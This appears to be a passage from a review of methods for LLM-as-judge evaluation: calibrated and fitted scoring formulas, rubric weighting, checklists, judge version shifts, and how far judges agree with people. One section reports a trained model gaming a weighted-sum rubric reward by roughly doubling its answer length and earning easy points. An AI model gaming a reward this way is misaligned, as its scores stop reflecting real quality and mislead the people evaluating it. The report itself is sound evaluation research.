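The weights $\theta$ and $w$ and the constant $c$ are fitted to human-scored examples. If the explanation adds nothing useful, the fit can set $\theta$ and $c$ to 0 and $w$ to 1, which returns the judge's original score, so in principle the correction should not make scores worse.

The judge was Prometheus-7B-v2, a small model trained for evaluation, and the texts were summaries from the same collection as SummHF. With 859 scored examples, the formula brought the scores much closer to the human ones, cutting the mean squared error from 6.35 to 2.63. But it did not order the summaries any better. The Spearman correlation with human scores fell slightly, from 0.315 to 0.292, and Kendall's fell from 0.272 to 0.214.

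The lower error reveals little about the judge. In Hong and colleagues' sample of these summaries, the human scores had a standard deviation of 1.74, so giving every summary the average human score would produce a squared error of about 1.74², or 3.0. Most of the improvement from 6.35 to 2.63 probably came from shifting the scores to the right general level, which requires no ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. An uncorrected Llama-3.1-70B had a larger squared error, 5.14, but ordered the summaries much better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.476.

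The results were better on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot responses, where the squared error fell from 2.23 to 1.43 and the Spearman correlation rose from 0.152 to 0.244. The explanations there evidently contained information about quality that the judge's scores did not reflect.

### Fitting with few human scores

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, fitted a smaller model, called Bridge, with only 20 to 320 human labels. Bridge assumes that each response has a hidden quality *Z* and that a rater's cutoffs divide the quality scale into levels. The probability that a rater chooses a middle level *k* is

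$$P(Y = k) = \sigma(\alpha_{k+1} - Z) - \sigma(\alpha_k - Z)$$

where the $\alpha$ values are the cutoffs and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The judge and the human annotators can have different cutoffs.

Suppose a reply has a hidden quality of 1.5 and there are three anchors. If the judge's cutoffs are 0 and 1, it chooses the top anchor with probability 0.62. If the annotators' cutoffs are 0 and 2, they choose the top anchor with probability 0.38 and the middle one with probability 0.44. The judge and the annotators differ only in how good a reply must be to deserve the top anchor, so moving the judge's upper cutoff from 1 to 2 makes their probabilities match.

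Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, on BiGGen-Bench and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Bridge's predictions were closer to the human labels than the judges' own probabilities. Ordinary logistic regression on those probabilities also consistently improved on the unadjusted values, so much of the benefit seems to come from fitting some correction, whatever its form. Putting the scored examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

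Bridge can also measure which features make a judge differ from people. It does this by treating the judge's view of quality as

$$Z^{\text{judge}} = \beta Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma^\top X$$

where *X* contains features such as length and $\gamma$ gives the effect of each one. All six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people's preferences would predict. For GPT-4.1, the length coefficient was −0.39 on BiGGen-Bench and −0.54 on Chatbot Arena. This is the opposite of the usual length bias. The data are observational, so something else about long responses could be responsible, and the differences between judges and people were not significant for technical questions.

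The finding shows a general problem with fitting. A formula fitted to these labels would add points for length, because the annotators liked longer responses more than the judges did. Its scores would agree more with people's, but they would be more valid only if the longer responses deserved those points. RULERS could have the same problem if it learned that long essays get high marks.

### Fitting only the cutoffs

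*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler fitted mapping. It tests whether chatbots show behaviours linked to users' delusions, using conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm. For each of 16 behaviours, GPT-5.1 quotes the relevant passages and scores from 0 to 10 how strongly the chatbot's reply shows the behaviour. Code then maps this score to a yes or no.

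The cutoff is 5 for the four behaviours that concern self-harm and violence, 7 for eight others and 9 for the remaining four. A score of 7 therefore counts as endorsing a delusion but not as expressing friendship for the user. Earlier work chose each cutoff to maximise precision, the share of "yes" verdicts that the majority of human annotators agreed with. This limits false alarms but means the judge will miss some cases.

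With these cutoffs, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority on 79.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.509, which is moderate agreement. The main text gives a kappa of 0.566 and an accuracy of 77.9%, but these figures seem to belong to Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers also tested. Moore and colleagues don't compare the fitted cutoffs with a single cutoff for all behaviours, so it is unknown how much the fitted cutoffs contribute to the agreement.

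This mapping has one fitted number for each of the 16 behaviours, all listed in a table, so it is almost as easy to inspect as a fixed formula. But the judge still chooses a number from 0 to 10, so the mapping does not remove direct rating's sensitivity to numerical scales.

### Do the weights matter?

If human scores are mainly useful for finding the right weights, fitting is worthwhile only where the weights matter. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), evaluators can choose the weights themselves, learn them from people's preferences, derive them from the correlations between criteria, or change them during training.

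Physicians set HealthBench's weights by hand, assigning points to each criterion, with negative points for faults. Code then divides the points a reply earns by the most it could earn. A reply that meets criteria worth 8 and 5 points but commits a fault worth −6 earns 7 points. If it could have earned 20, it scores 7 / 20, or 0.35.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested four weighting schemes on the same verdicts. One weighted each criterion by an importance rating from 1 to 5, which an LLM assigned. Another combined the criteria within groups, then combined the group results. The other two each added an adjustment to one of these schemes. The schemes picked the better of two responses 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA as the judge, and 71.3% to 73.3% with Llama-3.1-405B. The simplest scheme was the best with DeepSeek and within 0.3 percentage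 points of the best with Llama.

This resembles Robyn Dawes's finding that equal weights often predict nearly as well as optimal ones. Wrong verdicts were a much larger problem, and changing the weights cannot correct them. When the researchers edited a correct response to violate a single criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA identified that criterion and no other in only 26.8% of cases.

But Qian and colleagues tested only which of two responses got the higher score, and none of the schemes used human scores. The formula can matter more for the level of a score, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Even there, the better formula depended on the measure. On HelpSteer2, the fuller rules gave more exact matches than the weighted sum but put fewer scores within one point of the reference (80.8%, compared with 82.4%).

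Criteria with equal weights can also affect the total unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that a judge may separate good and bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose the judge's score on one criterion rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a reply meets it, but on another only from 0.4 to 0.6. Meeting the first adds four times as much to the total, although the weights are the same. Turning each verdict into a yes or no removes the imbalance but produces many more ties.

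### Letting the judge combine the criteria

A judge can also do the weighting itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which uses rubrics to train language models, distinguishes two methods. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and code calculates a weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria, with labels for their importance, and gives one overall score. Implicit aggregation is direct rating with a rubric, and the evaluator doesn't have to tune any weights.

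The choice has large effects when a model trains on the scores, because the model learns to exploit whatever the formula rewards. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compared the two methods in training a medical model. The table gives the model's HealthBench scores after 200 training steps.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
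| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

With explicit aggregation, the model met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, against 72.9% with implicit aggregation, but its answers became about twice as long. The report suggests that a weighted sum rewards every extra criterion met, whereas a judge giving an overall score stops raising it once further details no longer improve the answer. The developers chose implicit aggregation.

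A related weakness is that a response can fail a critical criterion and make up the points on easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one remedy: grouping criteria and awarding a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. The formula stays fixed, but what it rewards changes. In both cases, the problem is the shape of the formula, and better weights for the same sum might not solve it. Fitting would help only if the human-scored examples included the long or lopsided answers that a model learns to produce.

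### The reply for fixed formulas

Defenders of fixed formulas argue that human scores are expensive to collect. Each new rubric or scale needs its own scored texts, and an evaluator who has just written a rubric has none. Experts can instead set the values directly, as machine translation researchers do when they give each type of error a fixed penalty.

Sahoo and colleagues answer that evaluators usually have some human scores anyway, because they need them to test the judge. Their correction reduced the squared error with as few as 86 examples. But evaluators shouldn't use the same texts to fit a formula and to test it, since a formula nearly always looks better on the texts it was fitted to. An evaluator who divides 100 scored texts evenly has 50 left for fitting, which was too few for RULERS to beat calibrated direct rating on SummHF.

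The second argument is that people can audit a fixed formula, as in the parcel example. A short table of fitted cutoffs or weights is just as easy to audit, so this is an objection only to complicated formulas. With 44 fitted terms, the effect of one decision depends on the other trait scores and perhaps on the length of the text, so a student who asks why an essay got a 3 would have trouble getting a useful answer. Sahoo and colleagues' formula is even harder to explain, because the numbers in an embedding have no individual meaning.

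Defenders also worry that fitting can hide changes in the judge. Suppose the shop's judge usually chooses the middle anchor for replies that mention a refund without explaining how to get one. The developer then updates the model, and the new version gives these replies the top anchor, the same one it gives replies that do explain how. Under a fixed formula, the average score jumps and the evaluator has a reason to investigate. An evaluator who refits the formula to the old human scores might see no jump, because the fit lowers the value of the top anchor, even though the scores no longer separate the two kinds of reply.

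With a fixed formula, evaluators can notice this change only if they watch the average score, which could also rise because the chatbot improved. It is safer to have each new version of the judge classify the same old replies and compare its anchors with those chosen by earlier versions. Evaluators can do this with either kind of formula if they store the verdicts as well as the final scores.

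## Are scores steadier, and are steadier scores more accurate?

Supporters of fixed and fitted formulas often promise steadier scores. Researchers who prefer to test every judge on every task reply that people easily mistake steadiness for reliability. Norman and colleagues call run-to-run consistency "necessary but insufficient" in a judge. Their extreme example is a judge that always prefers the response it reads first, and so repeats every verdict perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B were both highly consistent from run to run but had a strong position bias.

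Good results on one task don't guarantee good results on another either. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.465 for agreement with people on MT-Bench, but 0.283 on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.875. Llama ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, though the judges were so close together on MT-Bench that ranks there mean little.

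A judge can also be steady because it misses real differences. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge should ignore edits that don't affect the measured quality and respond to small edits that do. In the parcel reply, changing "Sorry about the delay" to "Apologies for the delay" should not affect the verdict on whether it gives a usable next step, but deleting the refund should. Judges that averaged 0.945 on ignoring harmless edits scored only 0.319 on responding to edits that mattered.

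### Do checklists make judges agree?

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist method designed to make different judge models agree. People first divide each criterion into aspects, such as grammar and readability for fluency. They then write yes-or-no questions about these aspects, for example whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then adds variants and more specific questions, and removes any that overlap or don't fit the criterion. The judge answers the questions, and code calculates the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives a score of 0.75.

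Lee and colleagues compared this with G-Eval's 1–5 ratings, using 12 judges from 2024 to score news summaries from SummEval and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat. The table shows how well the judges agreed with each other, first using G-Eval and then using CheckEval. The kappa values are Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters.

| Judges | SummEval, alpha | SummEval, kappa | Topical-Chat, alpha | Topical-Chat, kappa |
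|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.09 → 0.48 | 0.19 → 0.48 | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| Large open models | 0.05 → 0.67 | 0.16 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Small open models | 0.06 → 0.24 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
| GPT models | 0.08 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.56 | 0.04 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.54 |

Agreement rose in every group, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the statistic. For the GPT models on Topical-Chat, the gain was 0.50 in alpha but only 0.04 in kappa. The paper's headline gain of 0.45 matches the alpha figures.

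The agreement figures for CheckEval and G-Eval may also measure different things. CheckEval's alpha and kappa are identical throughout, as they usually are for yes-or-no labels, so they probably measure agreement on individual answers. G-Eval's figures measure agreement on 1–5 scores. Two judges can easily agree on whether a summary contains spelling mistakes and still disagree on how good it is. However, Lee and colleagues report a further test in which the yes-or-no format did not account for the whole gain.

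*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, reports a gain that is harder to attribute to the format. When its judges first rated answers on a few broad qualities, the rank correlation between judges was 0.35. It rose to 0.82 when they then used a checklist for each question, which the researchers had fixed before scoring, and marked each item as met, partly met or not met. The researchers left the comparison with human experts for later work, so this is evidence only that the scores are steadier.

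*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026), which feeds CheckEval's answers into a fitted mapping, attributes such gains to an "error buffer", in which mistakes on separate questions partly cancel as long as no single misunderstanding affects many questions.

CheckEval's scores also correlated better with human ratings, but the gain was much smaller. On SummEval, the average rank correlation across the 12 judges rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Most of that gain came from three judges that had done badly with G-Eval: Mistral Small went from 0.18 to 0.45, GPT-4o from 0.32 to 0.50 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.24 to 0.41. The other nine improved from 0.45 to 0.49 on average, and GPT-4 Turbo only from 0.51 to 0.52. On Topical-Chat, Mistral Small's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47. G-Eval ran without its probability weighting, and using it might have narrowed the gap.

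### When a new judge replaces the old one

An evaluator who keeps the same prompt and rubric may still change judge models, because developers release new versions and retire old ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used 14,882 judge calls to study how this affects scores. In the main experiments, old and new versions of three open models scored machine-learning research proposals whose flaws human reviewers had already identified.

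The table gives the change in the average score in standard deviations (SD), the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed, and how far apart the judge placed sound and flawed proposals.

| Replacement | Average score | Top 30% changed | Sound–flawed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 0.73 → 0.24 |

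Gemma's shift could be due to chance. Part of the turnover in the top 30% is also rerun noise. The replacement added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, beyond what two runs of the same version would produce.

The disagreement might arise because the new judge knows more about the subject or notices different facts. To test this, Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract facts from each proposal, and gave the same list to both versions of Qwen and Gemma. If missing facts were the cause, the shared list should have brought the scores closer together. The gap shrank by only 0.060 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. Lists of irrelevant facts narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 SD, so even the small effect seems to come from having a list in the prompt, whatever it contains.

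This suggests that the versions differ mainly in how they turn information into a score. Zhang and Yang describe judge version *v* with the formula

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

where $z(x)$ contains the judge's assessments of proposal *x* on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ is the weight it gives each one, $b_v$ is its general leniency, and $g_v$ converts the total into a score. Qwen's change looks mostly like a shift in $b_v$. Gemma's looks like a change in the weights, because the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals but 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones. A single correction for harshness cannot undo that.

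Mistral's problem was in $g_v$. It could still find faults, but its scores hardly reflected them. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written reasons still differed from one proposal to the next. When the prompt asked only for a list of defects, Mistral listed 0.55 SD more for flawed proposals than for sound ones.

This is good evidence for computing the score with a fixed formula instead of letting the judge choose it. The evaluator then sets the weights, the leniency and the conversion, so two judges can differ only in the evidence they find and the categories they choose. But Zhang and Yang did not compute scores from the defect lists, and the defect comparison used only 24 proposals. The collapse also depended on the prompt and the task. A reworded prompt restored some of the spread, and the same model still separated good from bad in code reviews.

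In the experiment with facts, the lists covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, as measured by shared wording, so the versions may still have differed in which flaws they recognised. Short descriptions of the flaws narrowed the gap for Qwen, but this did not replicate on Mistral.

Restoring the old scores is not always desirable. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the old versions did, so forcing them to match the old scores would have lost that improvement.

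### Clarifying the rubric

Judges may disagree because a rubric allows two readings. An evaluator could use these disagreements to find the unclear parts of the rubric and rewrite them without collecting any human scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The test used 129,770 requests and covered SummEval, HealthBench and USR (a set of chatbot replies), all of which people had already rated.

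The procedure starts from a rubric divided into sub-criteria, 75 across the three datasets. The judges marked a sample of texts as passing or failing each sub-criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the 23 sub-criteria that Han and Kim's rule selected for disagreement, using the judges' reasons and the texts they had disagreed about. As a control, it rewrote 23 of the others, chosen at random, in the same way, because almost any added example or explanation might raise agreement. All five judges then scored new texts with each version of the rubric.

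The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed sub-criteria, with 95% intervals. The measure of human agreement is Kendall's correlation for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR.

| Dataset | Inter-judge alpha, against the original rubric | Inter-judge alpha, against the control | Human agreement, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
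| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the edits clearly increased agreement between the judges, and the control edits did not, so disagreement between judges does help locate unclear wording. But the judges came no closer to the experts. The interval rules out a gain much larger than 0.02, but not a smaller one. The drop in human agreement on HealthBench is not significant after correction for the nine comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

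The control edits barely changed agreement between judges, but they scored slightly higher than the targeted edits on agreement with humans. The differences were 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR, and each could be due to chance.

The likely reason is that the model rewriting the rubric has no information about which reading the human annotators intended. Suppose the shop's judges disagree about whether "you can ask for a refund" is a usable next step. The model adds a rule that an offer counts even without instructions, and all five judges now pass the reply. If the shop's supervisors think that an offer without instructions is useless, the judges have agreed on the wrong reading. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

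Agreement between judges rose with the rewritten rubric, but some judges became less consistent across their own repeated runs. On SummEval, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 gave different scores on 8.6% of items with the original rubric and 11.3% with the rewritten one. This rate also rose for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 6.2% to 9.2%, but fell for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 10.2% to 5.1%.

Each judge received the whole rubric and still assigned the final score itself, so the experiment does not test structured scoring. It does show that listing the sub-criteria without rewriting them is not enough to raise alpha, which fell from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench, and hardly changed on USR. The gains from CheckEval must therefore come from something else, such as simpler questions or a separate answer to each one.

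Han and Kim had also planned to let code replace the judge on some sub-criteria. The available code could detect repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and word overlap with a source. None of the 75 sub-criteria matched any of these, so they did not test the effect of moving sub-criteria to code.

One failure in the preliminary checks is relevant to structured scoring because the judge had the right evidence but chose the wrong category. A HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a response consisting only of such questions, correctly explained that it failed the criterion, and then marked the criterion as met, probably because of the negative wording.

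### When judges agree with each other but not with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared how much LLM judges agree with each other with how much they agree with people. In one of its two datasets, three people had rated each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The LLM judges were GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The figures are average correlations between pairs of raters.

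| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. It was 58% as high for linguistic acceptability and 66% for hallucinations. On those two criteria, the judges still agreed with each other about as well as people did, so agreement among judges alone would not have revealed their lower agreement with people.

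The study's geometry is a way of asking whether more judges would help. It treats each rater's scores as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows follows from their correlation *r*:

$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

The angle is 0° for a perfect correlation and 90° for none. To compare judges with people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one person and measured both that person and each judge against the average of the other two. On linguistic acceptability, the angle was 64.4° for the left-out person and 75.4° for a single judge. Averaging all five judges lowered the angle to 67.6°. The trend suggests that averaging an unlimited number of similar judges would lower it only to about 66.5°, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

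On hallucinations, the projected limit for a large panel was 64.6°, less than one degree worse than a single human rater's 63.8°. On task quality, just two judges beat the left-out human rater. A large panel would therefore be nearly as good as one human rater even on the criteria where judges did worst. Task quality is also the only evidence for the contrast between checkable and subjective criteria, and hallucinations are arguably checkable too.

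The other dataset, of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, gave much worse results. The average correlation with human scores was 0.093 for 14 judges, and only 0.123 for GPT-5.5. But the dataset has only pooled ratings from its annotators, so their agreement with each other can't be measured.

Tiwari's comparison of two small judges with nine annotators shows the same pattern. The judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, well above either judge's correlation with the annotators. Llama-3-8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5-7B but had a larger average error, at 27.7 points out of 100 compared with 18.6. Describing each 20-point band in the prompt was not enough to make the scores accurate.

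The judges' correlation with human scores varied widely by subject. Llama's was 0.592 on factual questions but 0.026 on mathematics, while Qwen's was 0.506 on mathematics but 0.130 on reasoning. The test conditions were unusual, because a very small GPT-2 model wrote the answers, many only a line or two long, and the annotators agreed with each other far more closely than people usually do on open-ended text.

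Shared errors are a practical problem because evaluators often accept the majority verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority verdict of panels of 5 to 17 judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. They estimate the risk for each item without human labels. An item counts as risky if the panel is nearly evenly split, if a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict, or if swapping the answers or rewording the rubric changes the verdicts. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the majority was wrong on 23.0% of all items but only 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk. With a simpler measure of the panel's uncertainty, the error rate in the lowest-risk half was 7.9%, so the extra signals helped only a little.

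### Steadiness and tracking change

Steadier scores can be useful even when they are inaccurate, because an evaluator sometimes only needs to measure change. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its chatbot improved between January and June, and its judge always gives 2 points too many. If the average score rises from 7.0 to 7.5, the chatbot has improved by half a point, because the 2-point error cancels out. Random error does not cancel this way, so a steadier judge helps. If it halves the random error, the shop needs only a quarter as many replies for the same precision.

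Changing the judge can make old and new scores incomparable. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the average score of 220 unchanged proposals fell by 0.73 SD, and 33% of the proposals switched between pass and fail. An evaluator who didn't know that the new judge scored differently would have concluded that the proposals had become much worse. Adjusting the new scores using a small set of proposals that both versions had scored reduced the share that switched to 19%.

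Zhang and Yang therefore recommend about 200 test calls on a fixed set of texts before a new judge goes into use. If more than half the scores land on one value, or the judge barely separates good texts from bad, the evaluator should not use it. If the ranking of the texts has changed by more than reruns would explain, the evaluator should keep the old judge or score the old texts again. If scores have only shifted up or down overall, a simple correction is enough. They settled on these thresholds after seeing part of their data and have since tried them on only two other judge replacements, so the exact numbers are provisional.

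This argument holds only if the judge's error stays the same while the chatbot changes. If the judge gives longer replies higher scores and the June version writes longer replies, the score rises even if the replies are no more useful. The judge's scores also have to rise when the chatbot improves. Llama-3-8B's scores for mathematics had almost no relation to people's scores, so a chatbot could get much better at mathematics without getting a higher score from that judge.

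## Is a split judgment closer to human ratings than an overall one?

In the closest comparison so far, with one judge and one set of checklists, splitting a judgment raised agreement with human ratings on one task and lowered it on another. Splitting should help if judges find narrow questions easier than broad ones, but the combined narrow verdicts often don't match what people think of the whole text.

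Many other comparisons change more than whether the judgment is split. Some also give the split version better criteria, and others compare it with a judge that sees two texts side by side, so the split may not explain the difference in agreement with human ratings.

### Essays and instruction following

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used texts that people had rated both overall and on separate criteria. Some were essays from three writing tasks in ASAP, a collection of school essays with overall scores. In a companion dataset, ASAP++, other people had scored the same essays on four or five criteria, such as organisation and word choice. The remaining texts were replies from InfoBench, which breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions. Three experts had answered these questions for 250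 replies and given each reply an overall score from 1 to 5.

The most direct test compares how well a judge's combined verdicts on the criteria and its own overall verdict predict people's overall ratings. The table gives the Kendall correlation of each with those ratings, using the best prompt of each kind. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both old models.

| Texts | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, split | Llama-3.1-70B, overall | Llama-3.1-70B, split |
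|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay task 1 (an opinion) | 0.437 | 0.401 | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Essay task 4 (on a story) | 0.695 | 0.682 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Essay task 6 (on an excerpt) | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| InfoBench | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

The overall judgment was closer to human ratings than the split one in six of the eight comparisons and tied in one. The differences on tasks 4 and 6 are too small to matter, but the overall judgment was clearly closer on InfoBench.

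Huynh and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with people's verdicts on each criterion. Adding three scored examples and background from the grading instructions raised GPT-4o's average correlation from 0.45 to 0.54 on task 1, from 0.66 to 0.67 on task 4 and from 0.58 to 0.62 on task 6. Llama barely improved, and neither judge improved much on InfoBench. The InfoBench examples may have helped less because they came with different questions, whereas the essay examples answered the same writing task as the essay under review.

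Rubric complexity may matter too. On task 1, which had the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with human raters more on most single criteria than on the overall score. The reverse was mostly true on tasks 4 and 6, which had simpler rubrics. Llama doesn't fit this explanation, because on task 1 it agreed with human raters more on the overall score than on any single criterion.

Long instructions seem to do more harm when the judge scores many criteria at once. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared giving judges the full scoring descriptions with giving them only the scale and the names of the criteria. With Llama-3.1-70B, the full descriptions raised agreement on overall scores from a QWK of 0.533 to 0.601. They lowered it from 0.321 to 0.235 on essays scored on six separate criteria, and from 0.414 to 0.394 on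 essays scored on three. These figures can't show that overall scoring is better, because the overall and separate scores came from different sets of essays.

### How the combining rule creates disagreement

Huynh and colleagues ranked essays by several scores using Pareto dominance. Under this rule, one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

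Suppose a teacher and a judge both give two essays these scores:

| | Content | Organisation | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Essay B | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The teacher prefers essay A overall because its better content outweighs its weaker language. The judge gave the same scores as the teacher on every criterion, but under Pareto dominance neither essay wins, because A is ahead on content and B on language. The judge's combined verdict therefore doesn't match the teacher's preference. Averaging the scores would have put A ahead, 4.0 to 3.3.

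The rule becomes stricter as criteria are added. If *k* criteria were unrelated and never tied, the probability that one of two essays dominates the other would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

This is 25% for three criteria and about 6% for five. Scores on real criteria tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more common than that. But Huynh and colleagues weighted the judges' scores by probability, which produces decimals, so a difference as small as 3.98 against 4.01 on one criterion can prevent a winner. People's whole-number scores would tie there. Task 1 had five criteria and the other essay tasks had four, which may partly explain why splitting did worst on task 1.

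Huynh and colleagues chose such a cautious rule because the two essay datasets measure slightly different things. The overall rubric for task 1 mentions awareness of the audience, which ASAP++ leaves out. ASAP++ scores spelling and grammar under "conventions", while graders using the overall rubric are supposed to ignore such errors. When human criterion scores were combined by Pareto dominance, they correlated with human overall scores at only 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681 on the three tasks, so a judge that reproduced the ASAP++ scores exactly would have done no better than that.

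InfoBench avoids this problem because the same experts gave both kinds of rating for the same requirements. It also combines the answers more leniently, by taking the share of "yes" answers. Yet the experts' two kinds of rating correlated at only about 0.53 to 0.55. One likely reason is that this share counts a minor formatting requirement as much as the main point of the instruction.

Where Pareto dominance does produce a winner, it summarises one person's views well. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MultiPref, where four people compare each pair of replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also choose the better one overall. Across 2,707 comparisons, the winner based on a person's own criterion verdicts contradicted that person's overall choice 0.6% of the time. The figure was 28.8% when the winner was based on the average of the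 other three people's verdicts. The 0.6% may be low partly because of a halo effect, but the gap suggests that who judges the criteria can matter far more than the rule for combining the verdicts.

However, the rule leaves many comparisons undecided. On HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judge chatbots on four criteria, it gave no winner in 22% of comparisons. Letting three criteria outvote the fourth settled another 2.5% of them. These new verdicts contradicted people's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where one reply dominated.

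An overall judgment avoids undecided cases only because the judge chooses the trade-off itself. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of replies with conflicting strengths, each in both orders, and did not say how to weigh the criteria. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off. When the prompt told it to use Pareto dominance, it picked no winners. With the same instruction on MultiPref, it still picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. It had applied the rule correctly to its own verdicts on the criteria, but those verdicts differed from theirs.

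### Whose judgment is inconsistent?

A checklist can lower agreement with people even when its questions look reasonable. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, varying their length and detail. Eight judges, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, answered each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave the final verdict themselves. The experiment therefore tests checklists as an aid to the judge, not a fixed formula that computes the score from the answers.

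Each judge first ran ten times without a checklist, then used one only where its verdicts varied. On LLMBar, where judges pick the better of two replies, this selective use significantly improved results in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six methods, while four other judges improved with none. Model size does not explain the pattern, since Qwen2.5-7B improved with five methods and Gemma 2 27B with none.

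When the judges rated InfoBench replies from 1 to 5, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly. For at least seven of the eight judges, some checklists gave better results than no checklist and others gave worse. No single way of writing the checklists was best for every judge.

Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time to find which ones lowered agreement with people, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. In the InfoBench checklists that had lowered agreement, 41% of the items improved it when removed. The researchers then read the most harmful items from both datasets and considered more than 85% of them reasonable. Of those reasonable items, 77% matched criteria that people had written for the same task.

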